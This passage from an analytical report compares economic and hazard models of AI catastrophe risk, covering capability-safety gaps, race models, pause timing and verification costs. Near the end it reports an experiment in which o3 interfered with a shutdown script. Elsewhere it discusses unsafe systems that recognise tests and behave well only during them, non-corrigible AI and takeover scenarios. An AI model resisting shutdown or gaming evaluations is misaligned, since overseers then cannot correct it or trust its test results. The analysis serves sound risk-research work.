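To turn a gap into a probability, a modeller needs an equation for the hazard at each combination of capability and alignment. Adding up that hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, which determines the probability of catastrophe. The published equations, some of which weren't written with AI in mind, differ in what they count as capability and as alignment, and in how much of one offsets the other.

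### Consumption and safety goods

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed one of the simplest in 2020, in an early version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. It describes an economy that becomes more dangerous as it gets richer. As Growiec and Prettner (2026) write it in *The Economics of p(doom)*, with some symbols changed here, the hazard rate is

$$\lambda = \bar\lambda\, c^{\varepsilon}\, Q^{-\beta}$$

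where $c$ is consumption, $Q$ is the stock of "safety goods" that society has built up to reduce the danger, $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ are positive exponents, and $\bar\lambda$ sets the scale. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, doubling consumption doubles the hazard and doubling safety goods cuts it to a quarter. Consumption stands in for capability and safety goods for alignment. Both are loose substitutes, since a vaccine stockpile would count as a safety good too.

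Growiec and Prettner call the result an "existential risk Kuznets curve". The hazard rises at first as the economy grows. Later, people recognise the danger and put more effort into safety goods, so the hazard falls, unless something like a coordination failure prevents this.

Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\lambda = \ln\bar\lambda + \varepsilon\left(\ln c - \frac{\beta}{\varepsilon}\ln Q\right)$$

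The bracket is the weighted log gap from the previous section, with weight $k = \beta/\varepsilon$. If $g_c$ and $g_Q$ are the growth rates of consumption and safety goods, the hazard rises whenever

$$\varepsilon\, g_c > \beta\, g_Q$$

Suppose consumption grows by 3 percent a year and safety goods by 4 percent. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the hazard still rises by about 1 percent a year, because consumption growth raises it by about 3 percent and safety growth lowers it by only about 2 percent. With $\beta = 1$, the hazard falls by about 1 percent a year.

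In their later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner replace the stock of safety goods with a policy choice. Growiec and Prettner write it as

$$\lambda = \bar\lambda\, c^{\varepsilon}\, x^{\beta}$$

where $1 - x$ is the share of output that society withholds from consumption to reduce the risk. Alignment is now a level of effort that society has to keep up every year. If the spending stops, $x$ returns to 1 and the protection disappears at once, whereas safety goods would still be there.

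The power function also relies on the strong assumption that protection improves without limit as society approaches spending everything on safety. Lowering $x$ from 100 to 50 percent reduces the hazard by the same proportion as lowering it from 2 to 1 percent, although the first step costs half of all output and the second costs a hundredth of it.

In this model, humanity can avoid extinction only if $x$ approaches zero fast enough for the total hazard over all future years to be finite. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and shrinks by 5 percent annually, the total is about 0.2 and the probability of catastrophe is about 18 percent. If it instead falls to half its first-year value in the second year, a third in the third, and so on, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain, even though the gap narrows every year.

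### Safety and performance in a race

Race models put the trade-off inside a single company. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager from 2023, in which competing developers buy computing power and split it between safety and performance. A simple way to write such a trade-off is to let safety fall as a power of performance:

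$$s = A\, X^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

Here $X$ is the resources spent on safety, $p$ is the system's performance, and $A$ measures how efficiently the developer turns those resources into safety. If $s$ is the odds of a safe outcome, the probability of disaster is $1/(1+s)$, which is 25 percent at $s = 3$. With $\theta = 1$, doubling performance halves $s$ to 1.5 and raises the probability to 40 percent.

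The logarithm of the odds of disaster is

$$-\ln s = \theta \ln p - \alpha \ln X - \ln A$$

This is another weighted log gap. For a given $A$, risk rises when $\theta$ times the growth rate of performance exceeds $\alpha$ times the growth rate of safety spending. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\theta = 1$, a developer who doubles performance has to quadruple safety spending to keep the risk constant. Unlike in Aschenbrenner's equation, the probability applies once, to a finished system, so it doesn't build up over time.

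In both cases the gap comes from using power functions, which always become weighted sums when you take logarithms. Neither economic theory nor data on AI requires power functions, so other functions are worth testing.

### Other shapes for the hazard

Growiec and Prettner begin with a probability tree instead of a hazard. They consider transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and write the probability of doom as

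$$P = p_1 p_2 \left[\,p_3 + (1 - p_3)\,p_4\,\right]$$

The first two factors represent capability. They are the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given period ($p_1$) and the chance that it then takes over society's key decisions ($p_2$). The other two represent alignment. They are the chance that the AI has the wrong goals from the start ($p_3$) and the chance that it starts with good goals but is non-corrigible ($p_4$), meaning that it resists correction when those goals turn out to be flawed or the world changes.

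Setting all four probabilities to 0.5 gives a 19 percent probability of doom. If transformative AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30 percent chance of taking over, setting $p_3 = 0.3$ and $p_4 = 0.5$ gives 20 percent. Growiec and Prettner emphasise that such scenarios lead to different economic outcomes even when the probability of doom is the same. The numbers are illustrative because, to their knowledge, nobody has asked experts for the separate probabilities. The tree also doesn't model timing, so a modeller who thinks that a rushed arrival makes misalignment more likely has to raise $p_3$ by hand.

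They then turn to dangers that build up after a takeover. They imagine an AI whose values became fixed before anyone realised that rapid growth was dangerous, so it produces no safety goods at all. Instead of running Aschenbrenner's formula, they use two milder ones. In the first, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption:

$$\lambda = \varepsilon \ln c$$

In the second, it rises towards a fixed limit $\bar m$:

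$$\lambda = \bar m\left(1 - e^{-\zeta(c-1)}\right)$$

Consumption is measured in multiples of subsistence, and $\zeta$ sets how quickly the hazard approaches its limit. If consumption grows by 30 percent a year, Aschenbrenner's power-function hazard with $\varepsilon = 1$ and no growth in safety goods also grows by 30 percent a year, while the logarithmic hazard rises by a small, constant amount each year.

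Growiec and Prettner use these equations to ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth, not to forecast catastrophe. The table gives their answers for growth of 30 percent a year instead of 1.75 percent, with the planner discounting the future at 3 percent a year. Risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. Every doubling of consumption is worth the same when risk aversion is 1, but when it is higher, consumption can improve life only up to a limit.

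| How the danger arises | Quantity limited | Most accepted at risk aversion 1 | Most accepted at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, at the takeover | probability of extinction | 45% | 0.28% |
| Rises towards a fixed limit | long-run hazard per year | 1.7% | 0.009% |
| Rises with the log of consumption | yearly hazard added by each doubling of consumption | 0.06 points | practically none |

The shape of the hazard matters most to the more cautious planner. This planner would accept a long-run risk of about 1 in 11,000 a year if the hazard has a limit, but would essentially never go ahead if it doesn't, because the hazard eventually grows past any level while the benefit of further consumption fades.

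Preferences change the answers even more. Raising risk aversion from 1 to 1.5 lowers the accepted risk by a factor of about 160 in the first row and 190 in the second. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which fit most estimates of how individuals behave, but they warn that nobody knows whether those estimates apply to human extinction. Their conclusion that society spends far too little on AI safety therefore depends on a value judgment as well as on the hazard equation. Because they left out the power function, their results can't show how much the answer changes when a modeller drops the weighted log gap.

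### When the required precision rises with capability

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, also starts from the amount of risk that people will accept, but uses it to work out how well aligned a system has to be. Safety engineers often limit the frequency $f$ of accidents that kill $N$ people with a rule of the form

$$f \cdot N^{\alpha} \le k$$

where $\alpha$ is at least 1, so a disaster that would kill ten times as many people has to be at least ten times rarer. Yao applies this to AI by letting the potential damage $D$ grow with capability $C$. The acceptable probability of catastrophe then shrinks in proportion to $D(C)^{-\alpha}$.

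Yao's model represents alignment as an error rate $u$, the share of inputs on which the system acts unsafely. Yao's theorem is that the highest permissible error rate falls to zero as capability grows without limit. Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and the chance of catastrophe is proportional to $u$. Then each tenfold increase in potential damage $D$ requires a tenfold cut in errors, so a developer who needed 99.9 percent reliability before the increase needs 99.99 percent after it. In logarithms, $\ln(1/u)$ must rise by at least as much as $\alpha \ln D$, so the requirement is another weighted gap. This requirement determines the shape of the curve from the previous section, but it doesn't give a probability of catastrophe.

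The general idea is plausible and fits Claude Mythos Preview, which was Anthropic's best-aligned model at the time but probably also its riskiest. The theorem is a stronger claim and needs stronger assumptions.

Yao states the result for any risk tolerance that falls as capability rises, but the proof requires a tolerance that falls to zero. A tolerance of 1 percent plus a shrinking extra amount, for example, would always fall but never drop below 1 percent. Yao gets to zero by assuming that potential damage grows without limit, but damage has a limit if the worst outcome is the death of everyone alive. With $\alpha = 1$, a rule that allows a disaster with 1,000 deaths once in 10,000 years would allow one with 8 billion deaths about once in 80 billion years. That tolerance is extremely low but still above zero. Someone who also counts all future generations could reasonably put the damage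 much higher.

The proof also assumes that every non-zero error rate carries some risk of catastrophe. If other safeguards reliably contained errors below a certain rate, the error rate would not need to fall any further. But they might not contain the errors of a system that is looking for ways around them.

The shrinking tolerance is also doubtful as a description of what society will demand. The AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Its own example of a cap on existential risk from AI is 1 percent per company per month, which it calls enormously high but possibly still very hard to meet. People may want advanced AI to be safer than aircraft, but competition could lead them to accept far greater risk.

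Yao then argues that nobody could reach or check the required precision. One supporting theorem is that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof builds a system with $m$ yes-or-no inputs. Checking this system means checking a logical formula on all $2^m$ combinations. The result covers error thresholds below $2^{-m}$. Yao concludes that no sufficiently complex system can meet a requirement of one error in a billion.

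But the threshold falls as $m$ grows. It is slightly below one in a billion at $m = 30$ and below one in $10^{30}$ at $m = 100$. The proof therefore covers the one-in-a-billion requirement only for systems with fewer than 30 such inputs, and a computer could check every combination of those. For more complex systems, about 3 billion failure-free random trials would support the one-in-a-billion claim at 95 percent confidence, if the trials resembled real use. Yao's best reply is that they wouldn't, because a capable system with the wrong goals would seek out the rare situations that testers missed. That is a serious objection to testing, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

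According to another supporting theorem, the robustly safe systems occupy zero volume in the space of possible systems, so training would almost never find one. The proof rests on the assumption that a tiny change to a network's parameters can always push its safety margin below the required minimum. This is true of a network exactly at the minimum, but one above it stays safe under small enough changes, because the margin varies continuously with the parameters, which is another of the proof's assumptions. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372 percent of 50,000 random policies met a 1 percent hazard limit, so a random search would find one in about 270 tries.

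A gap variable with a constant weight can be wrong even if someone measured the weight correctly on today's systems, because a given advance in capability may require more protection as systems become more powerful.

### Gan's hazard equation

Gan's model comes closest to a full account of how the two sides produce a probability. Earlier sections used parts of it. The complete hazard in Gan is

$$\lambda = \left[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\,\right] e^{-S}$$

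$F$ is capability on the index that runs from 0 at Automated Coder to 1 at Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and $\dot F$ is its rate of increase. The state hazard $h(F)$ is measured per month and the step hazard $k(F)$ per unit of capability gained, so multiplying $k(F)$ by $\dot F$ gives a hazard per month. Alignment appears only as $S$, the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards by the same proportion.

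Two more equations move $F$ and $S$ forward in time. The first is for capability:

$$\dot F = \phi(F)\sqrt{xK}$$

$K$ is the company's total computing power, which doubles every six months, and $x$ is the share that goes to capability research. $\phi(F)$ is how much AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, and it rises tenfold over the 18 months. Computing power grows eightfold in that time, so at full speed research becomes about $10 \times \sqrt{8} \approx 28$ times faster. The company takes 15 months to reach the halfway point of the index and covers the other half in the last three.

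The second equation is for safety knowledge:

$$\dot S = \sigma\, y(s), \qquad y(s) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{s/0.05}$$

Here $s$ is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, and $\sigma$ is the knowledge gained each month at the usual 5 percent share. In the model, $\sigma$ can vary with capability, but it is constant in the main scenario.

In this scenario, capability research speeds up as computing power grows and models improve, but safety research does not, because its rate of learning depends only on its share of the computing power. At a constant 5 percent share, safety researchers end the period with eight times as much computing power as they started with and much better AI assistants, yet they learn no faster. Capability pulls ahead partly because of this assumption. If better models also sped up safety research, the same 18 months would produce more protection,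 especially near the end.

The hazard also depends on speed, not just on capability and safety knowledge. At the end of the full-speed path, the unprotected hazard is 5.6 a month, half of it state hazard and half step hazard. The safety knowledge built up by then reduces it by a factor of about 4.7, to 1.20. A company with the same systems and knowledge that had stopped advancing would face a hazard of about 0.60 a month. Any gap calculated from $F$ and $S$ would be identical for the two companies.

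Gan has no measurements of $h$ and $k$, and works backwards from a required probability of 75 percent. Gan assumes that, at full speed and after allowing for safety knowledge, each unit of capability carries nine times as much hazard at the end of the index as at the beginning. Three quarters of the total hazard then falls in the second half of the index, which covers the last three months. Gan divides the total hazard equally between the two sources and scales it to give the required probability.

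That 75 percent already includes the benefit of ordinary safety research. By the model's equations, if $h$ and $k$ stay the same but research is half as productive, the probability at full speed rises to roughly 94 percent. Gan holds $h$ and $k$ fixed in this way in some calculations. In others, Gan rescales the hazards so that full speed always gives 75 percent, which represents a forecaster who is sure about the overall risk but unsure how much research helps. A comparison of results needs to account for which convention each one uses.

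The model stops counting hazard when capability reaches 1. Gan justifies this by arguing that an AI at that level, if still under control, might help align its successors. If it couldn't, the danger would continue and the 75 percent figure would be too low for the whole transition.

### Where the 8.3 percent comes from

The probabilities behind this scenario come from the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and alignment difficulty and gives numbers "for the sake of example". In its example, the chance of irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent at full speed and around 40 percent under a safety-case regime, in which companies must keep the risk estimated by outside assessors below a limit.

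Even the event is hard to define. The group notes that a takeover would probably happen in many steps. An early sign might be that a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, and a late sign might be that over a billion people are dead. Assessors who chose different thresholds for a takeover could give different probabilities even if they agreed about everything else.

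To turn these figures into a safety yield, Gan first converts them into cumulative hazards of 1.386 and 0.511. Gan then treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. During the pause, computing power stops growing and safety research continues at its usual share. Afterwards, the company follows the full-speed path. The yield has to satisfy

$$0.00235\,\frac{1 - e^{-12\sigma}}{\sigma} + 1.386\,e^{-12\sigma} = 0.511$$

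The first term is the hazard from operating the initial system during the pause, which is 0.00235 a month before any protection. The second is the hazard from the later takeoff, which a year of extra knowledge reduces. The solution is $\sigma = 0.0861$, which corresponds to the 8.3 percent a month.

The figure is the assessors' hypothetical 40 percent converted to another unit, not a measurement of how productive safety research is. A different guess gives a very different yield from the same equation.

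| Assumed probability after the pause | Later hazard removed per month of research | Months of research to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.6% | 19 |
| 50% | 5.8% | 12 |
| 40% | 8.3% | 8 |
| 30% | 11.0% | 6 |

The length of the pause matters as much. Each month of research would have to remove 15.6 percent of later hazard if six months had been enough to reach 40 percent, and 4.4 percent if it had taken 24 months.

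Gan interprets the regime as a pause, which differs from what the AI Futures Project describes. Under that group's proposal, companies would lower their risk in many ways besides waiting. They might choose safer but less efficient designs, pay for expensive monitoring or withdraw a model they caught misbehaving. In Gan's equation, the whole improvement comes from extra research time. The group also wants most of the delay to come late in the takeoff, when the danger is greater and the AI systems are more useful for alignment research, whereas Gan places all of it at the start.

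The group's arithmetic may not include a year's delay. The group puts the average risk under the regime at roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. A cumulative hazard of 0.511 spread over three companies and 18 months comes to 0.95 percent a month for each company, which is close to that figure. Spread over the 30 months in Gan's version, it comes to 0.57 percent.

In the companion paper, Gan calls the pause interpretation "a modeling choice" that makes safety research productive. If much of the improvement came from better designs and monitoring instead, the true yield of a month of research would be lower than 8.3 percent, and delay alone would achieve less than it does in the model.

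### Lower estimates of the risk

Since many forecasters put the risk far below 75 percent, Gan also runs the scenario with full-speed probabilities of 25, 10 and 5 percent. In the 25 percent case, the same 12-month pause reduces the probability to 10 percent. The companion paper also tests a policy that moves some computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early in the takeoff. That policy lowers the probability from 75 to 51 percent in the high-risk case and from 25 to 14 percent in the low-risk case. It removes about half of the cumulative hazard in both cases, but the reduction in probability is 24 percentage points in the first and only 11 in the second.

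These reruns vary the level of risk but not the productivity of safety research. Gan assumes that the pause reduces hazard by the same proportion in every case, so the yield is 8.3 percent a month however low the starting probability. A forecaster who puts the full-speed risk at 25 percent might well expect a smaller proportional reduction, say to 20 percent. The same method would then give a yield of about 2.3 percent a month, and halving the hazard would take two and a half years of research instead of eight months.

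## How capability and alignment progress affect each other over time

In the main scenario of Gan's model, capability and safety knowledge grow almost independently. Stronger models speed up capability research but don't help safety researchers, and a method that protects today's models protects later ones equally well. Gan also tests versions without these assumptions, using two equations. The first is for safety knowledge:

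$$\dot S = \sigma(F)\,y(s) - d\,\dot F\,S$$

Here $F$ is capability, $s$ is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, and $y(s)$ is the effect of that share on learning. The second is for the speed of capability research. For a given research model and a given amount of computing power,

$$\dot F \propto \sqrt{x + \chi s}$$

where $x$ is the share that goes to capability research. Together with the hazard functions, these equations contain four links between the two sides.

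| Link | Place in the equations | Main scenario | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable models speed up safety research | $\sigma(F)$ | constant | triples over the takeoff |
| Safety research raises capability | $\chi$ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Old safety knowledge transfers badly to new systems | $d$ | 0 | $\ln 2$, so half survives |
| Stronger systems need more protection | $h(F)$ and $k(F)$ | unprotected hazard rises about 1,200-fold | none |

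### Faster safety research

Treating the yield $\sigma$ as constant is probably too pessimistic because, as Amodei points out, researchers learn more from better models. A model that writes code for capability experiments can also write it for safety experiments.

The speed-up may still be smaller for safety research. METR estimates that capability at Anthropic has been advancing faster than before, but models were still poor at designing AI evaluations. Capability researchers can often check an idea by training a model and looking at its score. Safety ideas are harder to check, because a method that makes a model honest can produce the same test results as one that only makes it look honest. Automation could therefore multiply the number of safety experiments without adding much to S, which includes only real reductions in hazard.

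In Gan's alternative, the yield triples between the start and end of the takeoff, but the final stock of safety knowledge is only 37 percent larger. Capability stays in the lower half of its index for the first 15 months, so the yield gets close to triple only in the last few weeks. The final stock is almost the same if safety research benefits from the growth in total computing power and not just from its share.

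### Safety research that raises capability

The parameter $\chi$ measures how much safety research contributes to capability. At $\chi = 0.2$, five units of computing power spent on safety advance capability as much as one unit spent directly on capability. This matches the side effect of safety research in the AI Futures Project's modelling.

The effect of safety research on capability is small at normal shares but grows when a company tries to stop capability progress. Suppose a company ends all capability research, which normally takes 50 percent of its computing power, and moves that share to safety research, which normally takes 5 percent. Safety research now has 55 percent and contributes as much to capability as 11 percent spent directly on capability research would. The normal figure for both kinds of research together is $50 + 0.2 \times 5 = 51$ percent. Capability therefore still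 advances at $\sqrt{11/51}$, or about 46 percent, of its previous speed for the same model and total computing power.

In Gan's model, such a pause still lowers the probability of catastrophe by up to 49 percentage points with the side effect and 55 without it, if it delays no capability milestone by more than a year. The side effect makes planning harder, though, because a regulator who doesn't know $\chi$ doesn't know how much delay a given allocation of computing power will produce. In the companion paper, Gan finds that committing to fixed shares of computing power before knowing how safety research works has little downside in the tested cases, unless safety work also advances capability.

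### Knowledge that doesn't transfer

Some safety methods depend on features that later systems may not have. For instance, monitoring a model's written reasoning protects less if newer models reason in ways that the monitor can't follow. The term $d\,\dot F\,S$ represents this loss. If capability rises by $\Delta F$, a fraction $e^{-d\,\Delta F}$ of the old knowledge still works, so with $d = \ln 2$, half of what researchers knew at the start of the index still works at the end.

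This loss depends on how far capability advances, not on elapsed time, so a company that stops advancing loses nothing. A company that advances quickly can lose knowledge faster than it gains it. Solving Gan's equations with $d = \ln 2$ gives a stock of knowledge that peaks at about 1.05 around month 16 and falls to 0.94 by month 18. In the last days of the takeoff, research adds 0.086 a month to the stock, while advancing capability removes about 0.23. Safety researchers would still be learning as much as before, but their methods would reduce the newest system's hazard by less each week.

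A modeller who measures alignment progress by counting published methods would miss this, because old papers stay published after their methods stop working.

### Eighteen months of Gan's scenario

The hazard before any protection rises from 0.0047 to 5.6 a month in the main scenario, which adds about 7.1 to its logarithm. Safety knowledge grows by 0.0861 a month for 18 months, or 1.55. The log of the actual hazard therefore rises by

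$$7.1 - 1.55 \approx 5.5$$

and the actual hazard ends about 255 times as high as it began, at 1.20 a month.

The 7.1 has three parts. Each unit of capability carries nine times as much hazard at the end as at the start, which adds 2.20. Capability also advances 28 times as fast, which adds 3.34. The remaining 1.55 arises because Gan's 75 percent probability of catastrophe already allows for normal safety research. So 7.1 is not an independent estimate of how dangerous unprotected AI would be. If Gan had assumed more productive research and kept the same 75 percent probability, the calculated unprotected hazard would have been higher.

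Once those hazard functions are fixed, they can show what happens if research turns out differently. Gan reports the first two values of S in the table, and the other results come from solving the same equations.

| Safety research | Final S | Rise in log hazard | Final hazard per month | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 1.55 | 5.5 | 1.20 | 75% |
| Yield triples | 2.13 | 5.0 | 0.67 | about 61% |
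| Half of knowledge lost | 0.94 | 6.2 | 2.2 | about 87% |
| Both | 1.36 | 5.7 | 1.4 | about 78% |

Losing half the knowledge roughly cancels a tripling of the yield. The probability changes by up to 14 percentage points in either direction, but the log hazard rises steeply in every row because the required protection grows fast. Keeping the hazard constant would take about 0.20 of new safety knowledge a month at the start, a little over twice the normal yield, and 1.7 a month by the end, about 20 times the normal yield. A forecaster who extrapolated both sides' pace from the first few months would badly underestimate how far protection would fall behind.

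These links also affect whether it is better to pause early or late. Gan compares starting dates for a 12-month pause that moves capability researchers' computing power to safety. If the yield stays constant and no knowledge is lost, it is best to pause immediately. If the yield triples and half of the knowledge is lost, the best start is month 9.2, when researchers have better models to work with and less of what they learn will go out of date. The later pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, modestly more than the 44.8 from an immediate pause.

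### Bostrom's optimal delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should wait before launching AI far more capable than themselves. His main model has no equation for capability. The launch carries a one-off chance of killing everyone, which safety work reduces by a fixed proportion each year, but people keep dying of other causes during the wait. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that better medicine after a successful launch would raise this to 1,400.

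These assumptions lead to a simple rule. Let $m_0 = 1/40$ be the yearly death rate before launch, $m_1 = 1/1400$ the rate after a successful one, and $k$ the rate at which the log of the launch risk falls. People should launch once the risk has dropped to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}$$

Above this level, another year of safety work saves more expected life than the wait costs. If the risk starts at $p_0$, the best delay is

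$$T = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p_0}{p^*}$$

or zero if the risk is already below $p^*$. These are some of the delays listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
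| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

In all three columns, the delay rises and then falls as safety progress gets faster. When progress is 1 percent a year, waiting reduces the risk so little that the rule allows a launch at any risk below 69 percent, and a launch with a 50 percent risk goes ahead at once. At 50 percent a year, the rule requires the risk to fall to 3.4 percent, but safety work reduces it that far within a few years. The delays are longest at rates in between, where progress is fast enough to justify waiting but too slow to reach the required risk soon.

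Two people who agree that a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk could therefore disagree about when to launch. One expects the risk to fall by 1 percent a year and would launch immediately, while the other expects 10 percent and would wait more than nine years. Choosing a launch date requires a forecast of how quickly the gap between capability and safety will shrink, as well as an estimate of its current size.

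The specific delays also depend heavily on values. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for separate work. Someone who cared about those generations would consider extinction much worse and wait longer. The rise and fall of the delay is more general, because it appears whenever waiting does harm at a steady rate and risk falls by a steady proportion.

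### Before and after AGI-capable systems

Assuming a fixed rate of safety progress ignores any help from stronger AI models. Bostrom accounts for this help by dividing time into the periods before and after artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes technically possible to deploy. In the first period, researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know how the AGI will work. Once they have the AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall", a burst of rapid progress that fades as researchers solve the easier problems.

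One of the eight scenarios uses the following rates. The last column compounds each rate over the length of its phase.

| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Fall over the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI-capable systems | 5 years | 5% | 23% |
| First work on the real system | 0.3 years | 70% | 30% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 23% |
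| Fundamental research | no limit | 2% | no limit |

The first 0.3 years with the real system reduce the risk by more than the five years before it. The best pause after AGI becomes available is then 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent, 9.4 months at 20 percent and 1.3 years at 50 percent. (These results also include a discount for later years of life, a better quality of life after a successful launch, and some aversion to risk.)

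If people can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best policy in the model is often to go faster. In a scenario where AGI would normally take ten years, with a 20 percent initial risk and the same rates, the best policy is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Faster capability progress can improve the outcome in this model because it brings forward the period when safety research is most productive.

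That conclusion and the lengths of the pauses depend on rates that Bostrom chose for illustration and did not estimate from data. Across the eight scenarios and seven levels of initial risk, a pause is best in 44 cases. In 32 of them, it ends exactly when one phase gives way to the next, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. The best pause in those cases lasts until the fast progress ends, so anyone who thinks the fast progress would last six months or three years would get a different answer.

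Gan's assumption is more optimistic than Bostrom's in one respect, which is how long fast progress lasts. Gan assumes that 8.3 percent of the hazard is removed each month, which compounds to 64 percent a year, and that this pace continues for the whole takeoff. Bostrom allows a similar annual rate, 70 percent, for only 0.3 years. After 1.3 years, Bostrom's fast phases have cut the risk by 48 percent, while Gan's yield has cut the hazard by 74 percent. These aren't quite the same quantity, since Gan's yield reduces a continuing hazard and Bostrom's rates reduce a one-off probability, but they imply very different returns to a long pause.

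The models also differ on how dangerous it is to pause after building a powerful system. In Bostrom's basic version, a system that researchers are studying adds no danger until they launch it. If near-AGI systems instead doubled the ordinary death rate, the 9.4-month pause above would shrink to 3.6 months. In Gan's model, a company that pauses still faces the state hazard of its current system. A short pause that moves research computing power to safety stops being worthwhile after month 16.7 of the 18, because by then the system is too dangerous to keep running. Much of the case for a late pause therefore depends on whether developers could contain a very capable system while they study it.

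Bostrom's equations also omit effort, so risk falls at the same rate in a given phase whether developers spend the pause on safety research or on serving customers. In Gan's model, developers who put all their computing power into safety during a pause produce about five and a half times as much safety knowledge as those who put it all into customer services. A forecast of what a pause would achieve therefore needs to specify how developers would use the pause.

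### Making systems safer and learning how safe they are

The models above use a single rate for two kinds of safety progress: making a system less likely to cause a catastrophe, and finding out how likely it already is to cause one. Bostrom separates the two kinds in a later version of the model.

Developers in this version don't know how high the risk is when AGI first becomes available. They consider seven values equally likely: 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent. Safety work lowers the true risk as before. Each time it has fallen by another fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They choose a launch policy that depends on the test results, rather than a date fixed in advance.

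The seven starting values average 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, passing one test lowers that average to about 20 percent, even if nobody has altered the system. The true risk hasn't changed, but developers now have reason to think they are in one of the safer cases. If a modeller recorded this as a 60 percent cut in hazard and then credited safety research with further cuts at the same rate, the forecast would be far too optimistic.

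Testing can also make launches earlier and riskier. In the table, the first two scenarios start when AGI is already available, and the third starts five years earlier. Progress in the slower phase is 5 percent a year in the first scenario and 10 percent in the other two.

| Scenario | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
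|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI available, slower progress | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| AGI available, faster progress | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| AGI in five years, faster progress | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |

In the second scenario, average risk goes up because developers no longer wait six years for systems that keep passing tests. Bostrom counts this as an improvement, since the time saved benefits living people more than the added risk harms them. A regulator trying only to minimise the chance of catastrophe would disagree. Both would need to know how much of a fall in estimated risk came from safer systems and how much from better information.

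Real tests may also be less informative than this model assumes. Suppose an unsafe system recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves well in all of those, so that it fails with only a tenth of the assumed probability. After a pass, assessors who knew this would lower their estimate of the risk from 50 percent to only 48 percent, while assessors who didn't know it would still lower theirs to 20 percent. If stronger models recognise more tests, capability progress gives researchers a better system to study but also makes it harder to learn how safe that system is.

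### A gap that erodes alignment

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model in which a gap between what AI can do and what people can check causes alignment to deteriorate. Risk models usually treat a gap as a measure of risk instead.

The model compares two costs for every task in the economy:

$$\text{cost to automate} = \frac{\text{complexity of the task}}{\text{computing power} \times \text{knowledge}}$$

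$$\text{cost to verify} = \text{expert's wage} \times \frac{\text{time until errors show}}{\text{expert's experience}}$$

If computing power and knowledge both double, the cost of automation falls to a quarter. The cost of checking the work doesn't fall in the same way, because it depends on human experience and on how long mistakes take to appear. A bad investment may go unnoticed for years, while a bug that stops a program from compiling shows up at once.

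Let $m_A$ be the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a human wage, and $m_H$ the share that people can afford to verify. The measurability gap is

$$\Delta m = m_A - m_H$$

The gap is the share of tasks that AI can cheaply do minus the share that people can afford to check, so if those shares are 70 and 50 percent, the gap is 0.2. Catalini and colleagues argue that when the gap is positive, AI systems pursue measured results and drift away from what people wanted, because nobody corrects them. Alignment then needs continual maintenance, and for any fixed amount of human oversight, it decays only once the gap is too large.

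The gap also tends to widen by itself. People learn to check work partly by doing that work, so automating junior jobs reduces the supply of future experts. In the model, growth in experience depends on both education and practice. If the two matter equally, a 75 percent fall in practice halves the long-run stock of experience, assuming education is unchanged and no simulated practice replaces what is lost. At a given wage, verification then costs twice as much. When experts correct AI systems, they also create training data that makes further automation cheaper. Good simulators could replace some of the lost practice, and tools that make AI's work easier to inspect could lower the cost of checking it.

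However, $\Delta m$ doesn't determine the share of tasks that AI does and people can't check, which is what matters for drift. With 70 percent of tasks automated and 50 percent verifiable, $\Delta m$ is 0.2. If people can check only tasks that AI does, the unchecked share is 20 percent. If they can also check every task that AI doesn't do, it is 50 percent, because only 20 percent of tasks are then both automated and verifiable. $\Delta m$ can even be zero while AI does a great deal of unchecked work, as long as people can check an equal number of tasks that AI can't do.

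Catalini and colleagues support the idea of drift with experiments on AI systems that pursued a task against their users' wishes. In one, OpenAI's o3 interfered with a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers told it to allow the shutdown. These results make it plausible that unchecked systems would do things people don't want, but the experiments don't test whether a wider measurability gap makes alignment worse, because the researchers changed the instructions and not the cost of checking the system's work.

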